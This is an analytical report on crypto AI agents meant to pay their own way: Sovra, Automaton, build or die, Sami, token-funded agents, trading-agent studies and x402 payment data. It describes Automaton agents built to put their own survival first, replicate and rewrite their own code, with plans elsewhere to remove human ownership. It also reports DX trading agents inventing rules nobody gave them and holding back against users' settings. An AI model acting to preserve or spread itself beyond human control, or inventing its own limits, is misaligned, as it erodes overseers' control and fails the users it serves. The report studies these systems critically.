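Every six hours Sovra auctions a custom cartoon. Bidders say what they want drawn and deposit USDC in a contract on Base or Solana. The agent reviews the requests, picks the highest acceptable bid and settles the auction, which releases the money to its treasury. It then draws the cartoon and tags the winner. EigenCloud stresses that the project has no token. Sovra is the clearest case of payment for work among the five projects.

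With four auctions a day, Sovra's winning bids would have to average $6.75 to cover even $27 in daily costs. Its costs are probably higher, because it also produces videos, spoken narration and a livestream. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, writes that Sovra already earns commissions. The auction contracts record how much, and the agent's server also reports the total. But the operator or its friends can also bid, so the total may include their money.

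Accounts conflict on which bills Sovra pays. One part of EigenCloud's launch post describes an agent that earns stablecoins and pays for its computing without a human go-between, but the roadmap further down lists "It pays for its own compute and inference" as a future step. The post also describes the agent as already holding its X account, yet has it taking over the account later. EigenCloud's *Building for the Agentic Era*, written after the launch, says Sovra pays for its own computing within limits set by its developer. EigenCloud's *From wallet to company* goes further, saying Sovra reinvests its revenue with no human involved.

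The code repository for *Sovra* suggests that the agent doesn't pay all its own costs. Whoever deploys it has to supply access codes for Anthropic's models and for X, and those services normally bill the account holder. Sovra may pay EigenCloud for its sealed machine while a person pays Anthropic. This is a guess, but it would fit all these descriptions except the most ambitious one.

The repository also lists commands for stopping the agent and upgrading its code. EigenCloud called Truth Terminal a puppet because its owner could change its prompts. Sovra's developers can do much the same, but their upgrades are public and the hardware attests to the code, so outsiders can see a change. The last steps on the roadmap are to add a delay before each upgrade and then to give up ownership.

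Before that, the developers want prediction markets to decide on changes to the code. A contributor would propose a change, and people would bet on whether it would raise the treasury by, say, 25 percent. If enough money backed "yes", the change would go in, and the winners would collect from the losers once the result was known. The scheme is easy to manipulate while the treasury is small. If the treasury holds $100, somebody with a large "yes" bet can win it by buying a cartoon for $25.

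*AI Agents Evolving Into Self-Sustaining Digital Companies* (Lang, April 2026) still described Sovra as a current example, relying on a post by Eigen Labs.

### Automaton's survival rules

Two days before Sovra began livestreaming its work, the developer Sigil Wen announced that he had built the first AI to earn its own existence and replicate without a human, CryptoRank reported. The AI, called Automaton, is a program that anyone can download and run rather than a single agent, so one copy may support itself while another does not.

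According to *Automaton*, Conway Research's documentation for the project, the owner starts a copy by running the program and entering a name, a first instruction and an address to identify the creator. The program generates an Ethereum wallet and uses it to sign in to Conway Cloud, a service that sells virtual machines, AI models and web domains for stablecoins. It also registers the agent on Base. The documentation doesn't mention sealed hardware, so whoever controls the machine can presumably access the wallet's key.

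From then on, the agent's credit balance determines how it runs. With plenty of credit, it uses a leading model. When credit gets low, it switches to a cheaper model, checks on things less often and drops nonessential tasks. At the "critical" level it does as little as possible apart from looking for income, and at zero it stops. Cutting a $27 daily bill in half would make $100 last a week instead of four days, but a weaker model may also do worse work when the agent most needs a customer.

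Three fixed laws are meant to keep the agent honest when its survival is at risk. It must not harm anyone, even to keep itself running; it may earn money only through honest work that others choose to pay for; and it must not deceive people, though it may keep its strategy private. The agent can rewrite most of its own code but not these laws, and its creator may audit every change.

A successful agent can start a child agent on a new machine, put money in its wallet and write its first instruction. If parent and child both run on Conway Cloud, Conway could stop them both with one decision. A user wrote in a post on OKX that Conway Cloud, unlike Automaton itself, is closed source, which makes it hard for anyone else to run a replacement.

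The documentation gives no earnings figures, but it includes a command for the creator to add money, with $5 as the example, so an agent's survival doesn't prove that it earns enough to cover its running costs. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, by Tiphis, describes an agent called Fortune Cat that had run on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours and paid for its computing in USDC. A small opening deposit could easily cover those ten or so days.

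Vitalik Buterin, who had imagined programs that rent their own servers in 2014, told Wen he was wrong. In a reply quoted by ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026), he wrote that lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AI is bad for the world, and that today it means producing slop instead of solving people's problems. Automaton's second law could answer this objection, since paying customers give feedback. But a creator who keeps topping up the agent's wallet removes the pressure to attract them.

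### Two experiments with published accounts

The platform build or die hosts agents under similar rules and, unusually, publishes what they spend. Its *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026) lists the eight public agents with the highest spending in April 2026. Most sold simple data, such as crypto prices or the details of a contract on Base, for a few cents a call over x402. Each had run for 37 days on a deposit of about $15, so one person may have launched them as a batch. Together they had spent $51.73, or about 17 cents a day each.

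That is far cheaper than running an agent continuously, because these agents are inactive most of the time. Their income still fell far short of their costs. The busiest service, which tracked transfers between Base and other networks, had received 32 calls at one cent each, while its agent had spent $6.96. It averaged fewer than one call a day and needed about 19 to break even.

The agents' listed deposits may include their earnings. Each is $15 plus some cents, and for three agents the extra cents match or nearly match the number of calls: 19 cents for 19 calls, 20 for 20, and 31 for 32. If the extra is revenue in every case, the eight agents earned $1.02 in total, about 2 percent of what they spent. The platform answers the question of whether agents can earn money with "Yes — and many do," but that claim doesn't require agents to cover their costs.

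When a deposit runs out, the owner has 24 hours to add more before the platform shuts the agent down. *The Graveyard* from build or die lists 66 closed agents. Some ran out of money, and users ended others early. One woke up 950 times without getting a call.

The other published ledger belongs to Sami, an agent in Tokyo with a crypto wallet and a blog. Its story spread online as a success. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* repeats one version, in which a Japanese team gave six agents $600 each and left them alone, and only Sami survived, by finding freelance work. The article warns that this account comes from a single thread on X.

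*What $15 a Day Buys You*, a post on Sami's blog, samiopenlife, gives a much less flattering account. After 58 days the agent had cost $870, at $15 a day for model calls, and had earned $50 from one small software project. At that rate, $600 plus the $50 would have run out on day 44, so either the agent spent less than its full allowance or somebody added money. The post says that "someone" chose the daily budget. Sami may have done better afterwards, but it relied on an allowance for its first two months.

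### The projects compared

An asterisk marks claims that blockchain records can at least partly confirm. All other claims rely on statements by the projects or on outside reports.

| | Who can use the keys | Where it runs | Work | Source of money | Bills it pays | Who can stop it | Last known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Owner, through root access | Machine its owner controls | Posts on X | Gifts and memecoins* | None on record | Owner, X | In the news in October 2025 |
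| Spore.fun | Sealed program | Phala's TEEs | Posts on X, token launches* | Token buyers* | Hosting and model | Developers, Phala | Original running in May 2025, 13 descendants gone |
| Funding Agent | Sealed program | Secret Network's SecretVM | Chat | Donations* | Hosting* | Host | Working demonstration, undated |
| Sovra | Sealed program for the wallet, operator for other accounts | EigenCloud's TEEs | Cartoons | Auctions* | Computing, though accounts conflict | Operator, EigenCloud, X | Described as active in April 2026 |
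| Automaton | Whoever controls the machine | Owner's machine or Conway Cloud | Depends on the owner's instruction | Owner's deposits and any sales* | Computing and model* | Owner, Conway | Software released February 2026, number of survivors unknown |
| build or die's agents | Agent, on the platform's machines | build or die | Data services | Owners' deposits, x402 sales* | Computing, model and gas, from the deposit | Owner, platform | Eight listed as running in April 2026 |
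| Sami | Not stated | Workspace in Tokyo | Articles, small software jobs | Sponsor's allowance, one job | Model calls, from the allowance | Sponsor | Reported running after five months |

Most of the caveats about self-financing agents concern their income, although projects can prove income much more easily than costs. A blockchain records money that arrives in a wallet, but not a bill that somebody pays with a bank card. Showing that an agent finances itself requires evidence of both its income and its costs.

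### How many depend on a token

Qu and colleagues argue that agents of this kind are fragile because most have a single source of income, typically a memecoin. The projects in the table support the point about a single source, since each has one main source of money, whether that is token buyers, donors, bidders or an owner. In February 2026, Sovra's developers were still planning to add merchandise and sales of physical art.

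The second half of Qu and colleagues' claim describes 2024 and 2025 better than 2026. Two of their cases, Truth Terminal and Spore.fun, did get their money from memecoins. The Funding Agent, Sovra, Automaton and build or die's agents were designed to take stablecoins, and Sovra explicitly rules out a token. However, seven projects with unusually good records are a poor sample. Hu and Rong mention thousands of agents, with a large combined market value, listed on a single marketplace for the ElizaOS toolkit. If most of those have tokens, Qu and colleagues are still right about the typical agent.

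An agent can keep running on a single source of income, just as many small businesses sell only one product. How quickly that income can disappear matters more, and income from tokens can disappear faster than income from the alternatives.

### Why token income is fragile

The value of an agent's own tokens mostly disappears when it tries to spend them. Tokens like those of Spore.fun's more successful agents trade in a liquidity pool, a contract that holds the token and another currency and lets people swap one for the other. Many pools keep the product of the two amounts constant:

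x · y = k

Here x is the number of tokens in the pool and y is the value of the other currency. The price of one token is y divided by x.

If a pool holds 100 million tokens and $50,000, the price is 0.05 cents per token. A token with a total supply of one billion then has a valuation of $500,000, which is Spore.fun's threshold for reproducing. If the agent holds another 100 million tokens, they appear to be worth $50,000. When it sells them all, the number of tokens in the pool (x) doubles to 200 million, so the pool's dollar balance (y) must halve to $25,000. The agent receives $25,000, half the apparent value of its tokens. The price falls by three quarters, and the valuation drops to $125,000.

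Selling slowly doesn't help unless new buyers arrive in the meantime. Without them, the agent gets the same $25,000 in total, however many small sales it makes. Its hosting bill is due every month, whether or not anyone wants the token.

An agent needs attention to attract new buyers, but it only partly controls how much it gets. A change in X's rules can silence it. Trolls made one of Spore.fun's agents repeat an insult by sending it over and over until the agent's memory was full of it. The whole market can also fall, as it did in what Hu and Rong call the "meme-coin winter", and then all agents that depend on tokens lose income at the same time.

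Buyers also have little reason to keep an agent's token. Lang, summarizing Eigen Labs, observes that most tokens are not directly tied to anything productive. A shareholder in a struggling company may hold on because the company still has customers or equipment, but someone who bought an agent's token because others were buying it has no such reason. The last to sell bear the losses, which can be severe.

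### The comparison with start-ups

Defenders of token funding can reply that many start-ups also rely on investors' money and lose money for years before they have enough customers, and that these losses don't mean they can never support themselves. An agent could likewise use token money to pay for computing while it learns what people will buy.

This is a fair reply to the objection that outside money disqualifies a project, but it doesn't show that the agents were on the way to becoming a business. Investors in a start-up usually get shares and some say in how it uses their money, and they can refuse to put in more if it finds no customers. Spore.fun's agents had to raise the price of a token, which an agent could do without ever offering anything for sale. If the original agent's $114,072 could be spent at face value, it would have paid a $27 daily bill for more than eleven years, and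 an agent with that much money has little need to look for customers.

The comparison with start-ups fits projects without tokens better. The agents in build or die began with $15 and a product, as a very small start-up might, and within weeks it was clear that hardly anyone wanted the product. Sovra also had something to sell from the start, and Eigen Labs filled the role of investor. Its roadmap includes an auction of rights to the agent's future revenue, but only once the agent earns more than it spends. Buyers would be paying for a share of income they could check, which most buyers of agent tokens never got.

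## Agents that trade with real money

An agent that can't find customers can still try to trade, which requires starting money but no product, reputation or bank account. However, most trading agents with public results have lost money, and outsiders often can't tell whether an AI chose the trades.

### How an agent trades on a decentralised exchange

A decentralised exchange is a set of smart contracts through which people swap one token for another. Many of these exchanges use liquidity pools like those in which Spore.fun's tokens traded. A trading agent typically decides every few minutes whether to buy, sell or wait. To trade, it sends a transaction that specifies the pool, the amount and the worst price it will accept.

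For each trade, the agent pays gas and a pool fee, often 0.3 percent of the amount traded. The trade also moves the price. If a pool holds 100 million tokens and $50,000, the quoted price is 0.05 cents per token, and $1,000 would buy two million tokens at that price. But the price rises as the agent buys, so even before fees it receives only about 1.96 million, or 2 percent fewer.

Other traders can make this worse. If a bot detects the agent's public pending order and buys $1,000 of the token first, the agent gets only 1.89 million tokens. The bot then sells at the higher price and makes about $39 before fees. A strict price limit protects the agent by making the transaction fail if the price rises too far, so the agent loses only the gas fee. But in a fast-moving market, ordinary price changes will also make it fail.

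Trading suits agents without a legal identity because the other party is a smart contract. Amazon can turn away a shopping agent, but a liquidity pool accepts any valid transaction. Both halves of a swap happen in one transaction, so the agent can't pay and receive nothing, which can happen when it buys a report from a stranger. The token it receives may still soon become worthless, and Circle can freeze the agent's USDC.

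Trading income is limited by the agent's capital. An agent that costs $27 a day to run spends $9,855 a year. With $10,000 in its wallet, it would have to earn 99 percent a year after trading costs to cover that expense. It would need only 1 percent with $1 million, which it could also earn from a safe deposit without trading.

### Few "trading agents" clearly trade

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) is the broadest study of these agents. Yu and Sui are at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and Yu is also at Stanford. Zhao is at IC3 and Ava Labs, the company behind the Avalanche blockchain. Investors in the sector have little reason to exaggerate its failures, so the paper's unflattering findings are fairly credible. Its more hopeful conclusion, that the market is immature but the idea isn't flawed, deserves more caution.

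The study started with 1,900 AI-tagged projects from CoinGecko, which tracks token prices, and 182 venture-funded ones from the database Messari, with some overlap. It kept the 1,035 that operate on public blockchains, exist mainly for investment and describe themselves as using AI. The paper says that most of the original projects were infrastructure, such as computing networks, which seems inconsistent with keeping about half of them. The researchers then picked ten large projects with a range of strategies from the 1,035, so they aren't a random sample.

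Only three of the ten actively trade pooled money: Axelrod, Eliza and Alpha Arena (a contest between models). Two others follow passive strategies such as staking (locking up tokens in return for rewards). The other five give advice or simulate trades. One of these, AIXBT, had 421,080 token holders at the end of November 2025 but only $3,393 under management.

Even where a project's wallet was public, Yu and colleagues couldn't tell whether a program or a person had started each trade, because the blockchain records only a valid signature. They suggest that sealed hardware or cryptographic proofs could supply the missing evidence. A public wallet also carries a risk, because anyone watching it may be able to predict the agent's next trade and trade ahead of it.

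### ElizaOS and Virtuals

ElizaOS, one of two platforms the study examines closely, is the toolkit behind Spore.fun's agents. It became popular in October 2024 through ai16z, an investment DAO with an AI trader now called Eliza. An ElizaOS agent handles each message in three stages. "Providers" add information such as prices and wallet balances to the prompt, the model chooses among "actions" such as swapping a token, and "evaluators" update the agent's memory. Agents trade through optional plug-ins, so some can't trade at all. Anyone can read the toolkit's code, but outsiders can't check which plug-ins a particular agent uses.

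Virtuals Protocol is a launchpad on Base where developers create agents and issue tokens for them. More than 17,000 agents had launched there by September 2025. Each agent has its own wallet, tied to a unique token that identifies it. A planning program divides the agent's goal among specialised worker programs, which can trade if the developer has added that ability.

The ElizaOS team told the researchers that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. The Virtuals team said most agents were basic connections to outside services and few could do anything advanced. Two interviews are a small sample, but both teams had a commercial reason to present agents as more capable.

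The prices of agents' tokens bore little relation to the money the agents managed. The total value of Axelrod's token reached $22.7 million, while the agent's treasury never held more than $2,244, a ratio of about 10,000 to one. The comparable ratio is below one for established protocols such as Aave and Uniswap.

### Gains in the treasuries, losses for the holders

Yu and colleagues studied the financial results of 11 projects on Solana with public treasuries. Seven were built on ElizaOS, and the other four were Truth Terminal, Zerebro, Lola and Nuclease DAO. They left out Virtuals because its users must buy the platform's own currency before buying any agent's token, which makes it hard to tell who invested in what.

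They calculated the profit of each treasury and of 925,323 wallets that had held the projects' tokens. The method infers trades from changes in a wallet's daily balance and assumes that holders sell their oldest tokens first. The profit on day t is

profit(t) = R(t) + q(t) · p(t) − C(t)

R is the profit from all sales so far, q is the number of tokens left, p is their price, and C is what the holder paid for them. Suppose a holder buys 100 tokens at $1 and another 100 at $3, then sells the first 100 at $2, for a profit of $100. If the price then falls to 50 cents, the remaining tokens, which cost $300, are worth $50, and the holder has lost $150 overall.

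By the end of February 2026, the agents' treasuries were up $34.3 million, but holders of the agents' tokens were down $191.7 million. A treasury contains a mix of tokens, while holders mainly own the agent's token, so the difference doesn't mean that the agents traded well at their holders' expense. Truth Terminal's treasury, for example, had lost money, but its holders were up $24.1 million.

The holders' total depends heavily on one project. Aiccelerate DAO has about 1 percent of the wallets but accounts for roughly $166 million of the net loss, based on multiplying its average loss by its number of wallets. A single wallet there lost $56.7 million. The method used to calculate each wallet's result may distort such cases, because it doesn't separate token transfers from purchases and sales. The median holder lost between nothing and $29.69, depending on the project.

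The net figure is also much smaller than the total gains and losses. The top 1 percent of profitable wallets (2,590 wallets) made $1.81 billion, or 81.4 percent of all gains. This implies total gains of about $2.2 billion and total losses of about $2.4 billion. About 62 percent of wallets lost money.

The paper calls the treasuries' gains "paper gains", which suggests that the agents still hold the tokens. But Eliza, with by far the largest treasury, had only $138,957 under management at the end of November 2025, down from a peak of $23 million. An unrealised gain can't exceed the value of what a wallet contains. If Eliza's reported gain and its November balance cover the same wallet, most of the gain must come from tokens that had already left it.

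The study covers a single boom and bust. Agent tokens fell 93 percent on average from their peaks, while Solana's own currency fell 54 percent from its high during the same period. The paper doesn't compare the agents' gains with their running costs, so a profitable treasury in this study doesn't show that the agent was self-financing.

### A market with 3,505 agents

The clearest test of trading agents was DX Terminal Pro, a market built for them that DX Research Group ran on Base for 21 days, from 26 February to 18 March 2026. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*. They all belong to DX Research Group, and many of their measurements come from the group's internal logs, though the trades are public.

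Users put 4,984 ether into 3,505 vaults, one per wallet. Each vault had its own agent, and all the agents used Qwen3-235B. Users set five sliders, including ones for trading frequency and risk, and could add written instructions. They couldn't pick trades, but they could pause the agent, withdraw ether it hadn't invested, or sell everything in an emergency.

The agents could trade only 12 memecoins, all launched for the event. About every five minutes, the model had to choose to buy, sell or observe. Code outside the model then checked the token, the balance, and the size and price of the trade. The agent could swap tokens but couldn't withdraw money, change the user's settings or call any other contract, so it couldn't use its profits to pay for its own server.

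Each swap cost 2.3 percent, made up of 2.0 percent for the protocol and 0.3 percent for the people who supplied the pool's money. If an agent swaps its whole balance 20 times and prices never change, it keeps

0.977^20 ≈ 0.628

of its money, a loss of about 37 percent. At 0.3 percent per swap, it would lose less than 6 percent. With the higher fee, a token has to rise by 4.8 percent before an agent can buy and resell it without a loss. Agents on the highest activity setting traded in 16.8 percent of their turns, or about 48 times a day, although they often used only part of their balance.

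Fees on about $20 million of trades come to roughly $460,000, or $131 per vault. Running the model probably cost less. At MiniMax's prices for M2.5, the 70 billion tokens the agents processed would have cost between $6 and $48 per vault, depending on how many were output tokens.

### Failures and fixes

Before the launch, the team revised the agents' prompt 24 times in about three weeks and replayed 3,000 recorded situations to compare versions. It found five main failures:

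- **Invented rules.** In 57 percent of decisions to sell, agents cited rules that nobody had given them, such as "Rule A". The team removed law-like wording and told the agents that past decisions were not precedents, which cut the share to 3 percent.
- **Excessive fear of fees.** When the sentence about the 2.3 percent fee stood in the eighth paragraph of the prompt, 3 percent of the agents' explanations mentioned it. When the team moved it to the first paragraph, 74 percent did. Presenting the fee alongside the tokens' typical daily price moves reduced the share of decisions to wait that were mainly about fees from 32.5 percent to below 10 percent.
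- **Misread payouts.** The event periodically eliminated the smallest token and compensated its holders. When a token called DOGPANTS crashed before its elimination in a test, agents sent 4,938 sell orders in three hours, even though holding on could have paid better. After the team put the payout ahead of the crash in the prompt, the share of capital that agents invested rose from 42.9 to 78.0 percent.
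- **Suggestions taken as rules.** The team gave agents percentages as a loose guide to how often they should wait. The agents treated these as targets, and those on the highest activity setting ended up trading less than those on the middle one. Replacing the numbers with comparisons in words fixed this.
- **Trading by the clock.** Some agents treated the time since their last trade as a reason to trade again. A ban on fixed rhythms and a more selective memory made this less common.

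The team then froze the prompt for the whole event. The sliders changed the agents' behaviour in the intended direction. For example, trade frequency rose sixfold from the lowest setting to the highest. The network carried out 99.9 percent of the trades the agents submitted, not counting those the checks had already rejected. This figure doesn't measure whether the trades were good.

### What the tournament's agents earned

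A follow-up paper, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), reports the financial results. The median vault returned 49.2 percent of the money put in, and 16.2 percent of vaults made a profit. Users withdrew 4,589 ether in total, 92 percent of what they had deposited. That share could be higher than the median because large vaults did better than small ones, or because users withdrew ether that their agents had never invested.

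The team counted it as progress that agents invested more of their capital after the fixes, but an agent that never traded would have beaten the median vault. Agents that hesitated because of the fee misjudged their users' instructions, though waiting may have been the better financial decision.

The agents also tended to act together. On the third or fourth day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents couldn't communicate, but they all used the same model and saw the same prices, and each purchase made the token look more popular to the next agent. Late buyers in such a rush pay the highest price. Barton and colleagues don't claim to know how much the shared model contributed, and they note that human speculators behave in much the same way.

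The paper limits its claims to one event, one model, a short list of tokens and an unusually high fee. It also warns that comparisons between users don't prove cause. Of the 87 owners who used the sliders and the strategy form but never the chat, 41 percent made a profit, but owners in this group may simply have been more careful.

The group's next agents traded perpetual futures on the exchange Hyperliquid from June to August 2026. These contracts track a price, have no end date and let traders borrow to enlarge their bets. Most of the accounts used simulated money at real prices. By 26 July, the agents had lost $217,000 at a fee of 0.055 percent per trade. They would still have lost $148,000 without fees, so a high fee can't explain the results. In one week in August, 15 percent of active agents made money, compared with 53 percent of ordinary traders' accounts on the same exchange.

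Much of the loss came from borrowing. The agents typically took positions worth five times their own stake, however volatile the price was. The exchange forcibly closes such a position when losses use up the stake. This happened to only 3.2 percent of positions, but those accounted for 74 percent of gross losses. The simulation ignored the effect of the agents' own trades on the price and closed losing positions later than the real exchange would have, so the results with real money would probably have been worse.

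In June, the group replayed 416 recorded situations with three leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. Running the test cost $8.25 with Qwen3.7-plus and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5. A replay can't show what the models would have earned in a live market, but the result gives a self-financing agent little reason to pay for the more expensive model for this kind of trading.

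### Contests with $10,000 accounts

In the Alpha Arena contest, the research lab Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Hyperliquid without human intervention, and scored them publicly. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* presents the contest as a test of whether a general model can trade with minimal guidance.

The first season lasted just over two weeks and ended on 3 November 2025. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231, DeepSeek with $10,489, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with $5,799, Gemini 2.5 Pro with $5,445, Grok with $4,208 and GPT-5 with $4,126. Their combined balance fell from $60,000 to $42,298. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts the largest loss at 63 percent, slightly more than ForkLog's balances imply. One account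 per model over two weeks is too little evidence to rank the models. Although Qwen3 Max finished first, another Qwen model ran every vault in DX Terminal Pro, where the median vault lost half its money.

In a prediction market, a contract pays $1 if a stated event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a 60 percent chance. An agent makes money only if it judges the odds better than other traders do, by enough to cover its costs. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on the exchange Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. All six lost between 16.0 and 30.8 percent of their money. Models that did more research didn't get better results.

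The same models lost an average of only 1.1 percent on another exchange, Polymarket, over the last four weeks. They could search all of its markets, whereas on Kalshi they had to choose from a fixed list. But they made about a third as many trades per day on Polymarket, and one model made none, so the smaller losses may partly reflect less betting.

Some studies do report profits. *When Agents Trade* (2025) concludes that language-model agents can trade profitably in live markets, though Barton and colleagues describe the study's market as simulated. Its best example gained 40.83 percent on Tesla shares, but no agent or model did best across all assets. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 34.5 percent between March and August 2026, compared with 14.4 percent for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. That account also used simulated money, fell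 further than the fund during that period, and ran on fixed fallback rules, so its profit is weak evidence about whether a language model can trade.

### Olas agents and staking rewards

Olas, a project whose agents bet on prediction markets for their users, has the longest trading record. Olas' *Introducing the Agent Economy Explorer* (2026) counts more than 14 million transactions since July 2023 by its Omenstrat agents, which trade on a market called Omen. Before they bet, these agents pay other agents to estimate an event's probability (Olas, *On-demand Agent-Powered Predictions*). A newer agent, Polystrat, had made nearly 14,700 trades on Polymarket by early April, according to Olas' quarterly roundup (2026). It runs on the user's computer and acts within permissions the user grants (Olas, *Introducing Polystrat, an AI Agent That Trades Polymarket on Autopilot*).

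Olas agents can earn rewards for being active, so a large number of trades doesn't show that the trades make money. *The Prediction Agent Economy* gives two reasons to run a trader, listing staking rewards before profit. To qualify for these rewards, an agent must lock up enough OLAS, the project's token, and carry out a certain kind of activity every day.

Olas reports the two kinds of income separately. Olas' *Data verification* defines a "partial" return, which covers only profit from prediction markets, and a "final" return, which adds staking rewards. Both subtract costs such as bets, gas and forecast fees. Suppose an agent bets $100 in a month, pays $2 in gas and fees, and gets $96 back. Its partial return is a loss of about 6 percent. If it also receives $10 worth of OLAS in staking rewards, its final return is a gain of about 4 percent.

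Only the partial return measures trading skill. The rewards are a subsidy, so an accurate test of self-financing has to exclude them. They can also change what the agent does. In this example, the user has reason to keep the agent betting even though it loses $6 a month on its bets, because the activity earns $10 in rewards. The rewards' value depends on the price of OLAS, so the agent still relies on people buying a token, much as Spore.fun's agents did.

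## Agents that buy and sell services

Olas agents that pay for a forecast before betting buy it from another agent. Services are also sold over x402, a protocol for paying for web requests, and the public record of these sales held about 199 million payments by September 2026. On Base, the busiest network for x402, most payments are between linked wallets, and spending that clearly looks like an AI agent's comes to about $10,000 a month.

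### What is on sale

Most sellers offer tools for programs. For example, Firecrawl extracts the content of web pages for one cent per query, Browserbase rents out browser sessions, and Freepik generates images (Levine, *The honest number behind AI agent payments*). All three also accept cards, but with x402 a program can try a tool once without a subscription. Levine, an investment partner at the venture capital firm a16z crypto, bought the data for the article over x402 for 47 cents.

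Some buyers have no interest in crypto. StableEnrich, a service from Merit Systems, combines data from sources such as Google Maps and Whitepages and charges pennies per request. Its customers are sales teams whose agents look up potential clients.

Calls to language models are the largest category of agent purchases, followed by data and search services, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), which summarises a report by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. A model call might cost 2 cents for an answer to a question and 8 cents for a piece of code. US wallets make 88.1 percent of the payments for model calls. Buying model calls from its wallet makes an agent more independent, because it doesn't need an account in somebody's name at a model company.

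The money usually comes from a developer, who puts USDC into a program's wallet and lets the program spend it without approval for each purchase (Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*). These purchases are income for the sellers, but they don't show that the buyers can earn the money they spend.

What people and programs buy over x402 has changed quickly. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a study by the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, sorted the identifiable sellers on Base by month. In late 2025, much of the money went into creating memecoins, and one AI analysis service had a burst of sales. In the first half of 2026, a single payment contract received most of the money. In mid-2026, AI services returned, this time through a service that routes agents' payments.

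### Sorting the payments on Base

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this market. It covers 280 days on Base, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026.

Nothing on the blockchain marks a transfer as an x402 payment, because the web request happens elsewhere, so Ling and colleagues counted USDC transfers that used a signed authorisation and came through one of 30 known facilitators. They found 136,708,672 payments worth $44.1 million, from 491,587 wallets to 116,781 addresses. The total depends heavily on this rule. Counting every transfer with a signed authorisation, whatever its source, would have given $772 million, and counting every USDC transfer by any address that had ever submitted such a transfer would have given $42 billion.

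The researchers then traced where the paying wallets got their money and where the recipients sent it. They grouped wallets into a cluster if a single source had funded them and hardly anyone else, or if their addresses shared an unusual ending that chance wouldn't produce. Exchanges didn't count as a shared source, since their customers have nothing else in common. Each payment then went into one of three groups:

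- **Fictitious:** a wallet paid itself, or the payment took place in a cluster that no money left.
- **Internal:** payer and recipient belonged to the same cluster, but some money did leave it.
- **Unattributed:** the recipient was outside any cluster the payer belonged to.

| | Payments | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 29.0 million | 21.2% | $23.9 million | 54.1% |
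| Internal | 87.2 million | 63.8% | $7.4 million | 16.8% |
| Unattributed | 20.5 million | 15.0% | $12.8 million | 29.1% |

Three wallets made nearly all the fictitious payments. They paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of one another. This group accounts for more than half the value because a wallet that pays itself can keep reusing the same dollar.

The largest internal cluster belongs to an operator called lnpay. One address put in $10,000 and sent it to 337 wallets in amounts of $40 or $50. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's main address, which received $415,765 and sent $408,848 of it back to the funder. The remaining $6,917 went elsewhere, so the payments count as internal rather than fictitious.

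Such a pattern could be innocent, because a platform that holds its customers' money might record their use of a service as payments between its own wallets. Ling and colleagues don't accuse lnpay or anyone else of faking demand. They compare such payments to entries in a payment company's internal ledger, which nobody would count as sales to new merchants. Some clusters are also based only on a shared funder. If all of these were independent customers, the combined share of fictitious and internal payments would fall from 85 to 72 percent.

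### How much of the trade is independent

Ling and colleagues give a range for independent trade. At most $20.3 million, the total of the internal and unattributed groups, could be real payments between separate parties. The low end is $187,861, the only part of the unattributed money that demonstrably reached a seller listed in the Bazaar, Coinbase's directory of x402 services. The rest of the unattributed money went to unidentified addresses, which might be private services or ordinary wallets.

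The upper figure is more than 100 times the lower one, and the lower one isn't a strict minimum. An operator who funds each wallet separately through an exchange leaves no shared funding source to find, so some of the $187,861 could also come from sellers buying from themselves.

The researchers tried to narrow the range by looking at payers' behaviour. Seven people labelled 500 payers as organic or not, and models trained on those labels classified 88 percent of the unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured ones. This is weak evidence, because real agents are also automated and often pay the same small amount repeatedly, so the labellers may have mistaken them for fakes.

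Time of day separates the groups better. Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each payer's activity rose and fell over 24 hours, with zero meaning a constant rate. The median was 0.79 for customers of listed services with no known link to an operator, and 0.08 for payers in the fictitious group. The customers' daily rhythm suggests that people start their programs during working hours. But an agent that worked around the clock for its own benefit would look like a script on this test.

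### Why the number of payments can't show adoption

An operator can inflate the payment count at almost no cost, because the facilitator pays the gas and the operator keeps the money if it controls both wallets. Even if all of the $6,917 that left lnpay's cluster was a cost, each of its payments cost only about 0.02 cents.

Ling and colleagues estimate that gas for all 136.7 million payments cost about $356,000, or about a quarter of a cent per payment. A second estimate, from a broader sample of receipts, is $143,000. Either way, the facilitators paid for the gas, and about two thirds of the money went on payments by the operators that the researchers could name.

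There is also an incentive to inflate payment counts, because the website x402scan ranks services by the number of payments they complete and several crypto tokens rely on high counts for their appeal. The paper calls the payment count a Goodhart metric, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to raise it.

On 1 January 2026 Coinbase began charging for its facilitator, and the number of daily payments fell by about 684,000. Repeating the 27 million self-payments, which had been free, would now cost about $27,000 at a tenth of a cent each. The drop fits the view that free gas had kept the count high, but several large groups of wallets shut down in the same month, and Ling and colleagues can't separate the two effects.

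The number of payers also fell from 175,234 in October 2025 to 118,764 in November, while payments rose steeply to 64.3 million. By January there were only 14,581 payers, who made an average of 832 payments each, up from 23 in October. The October boom came from PING, a token that people created by making x402 payments, so it is weak evidence of demand for services.

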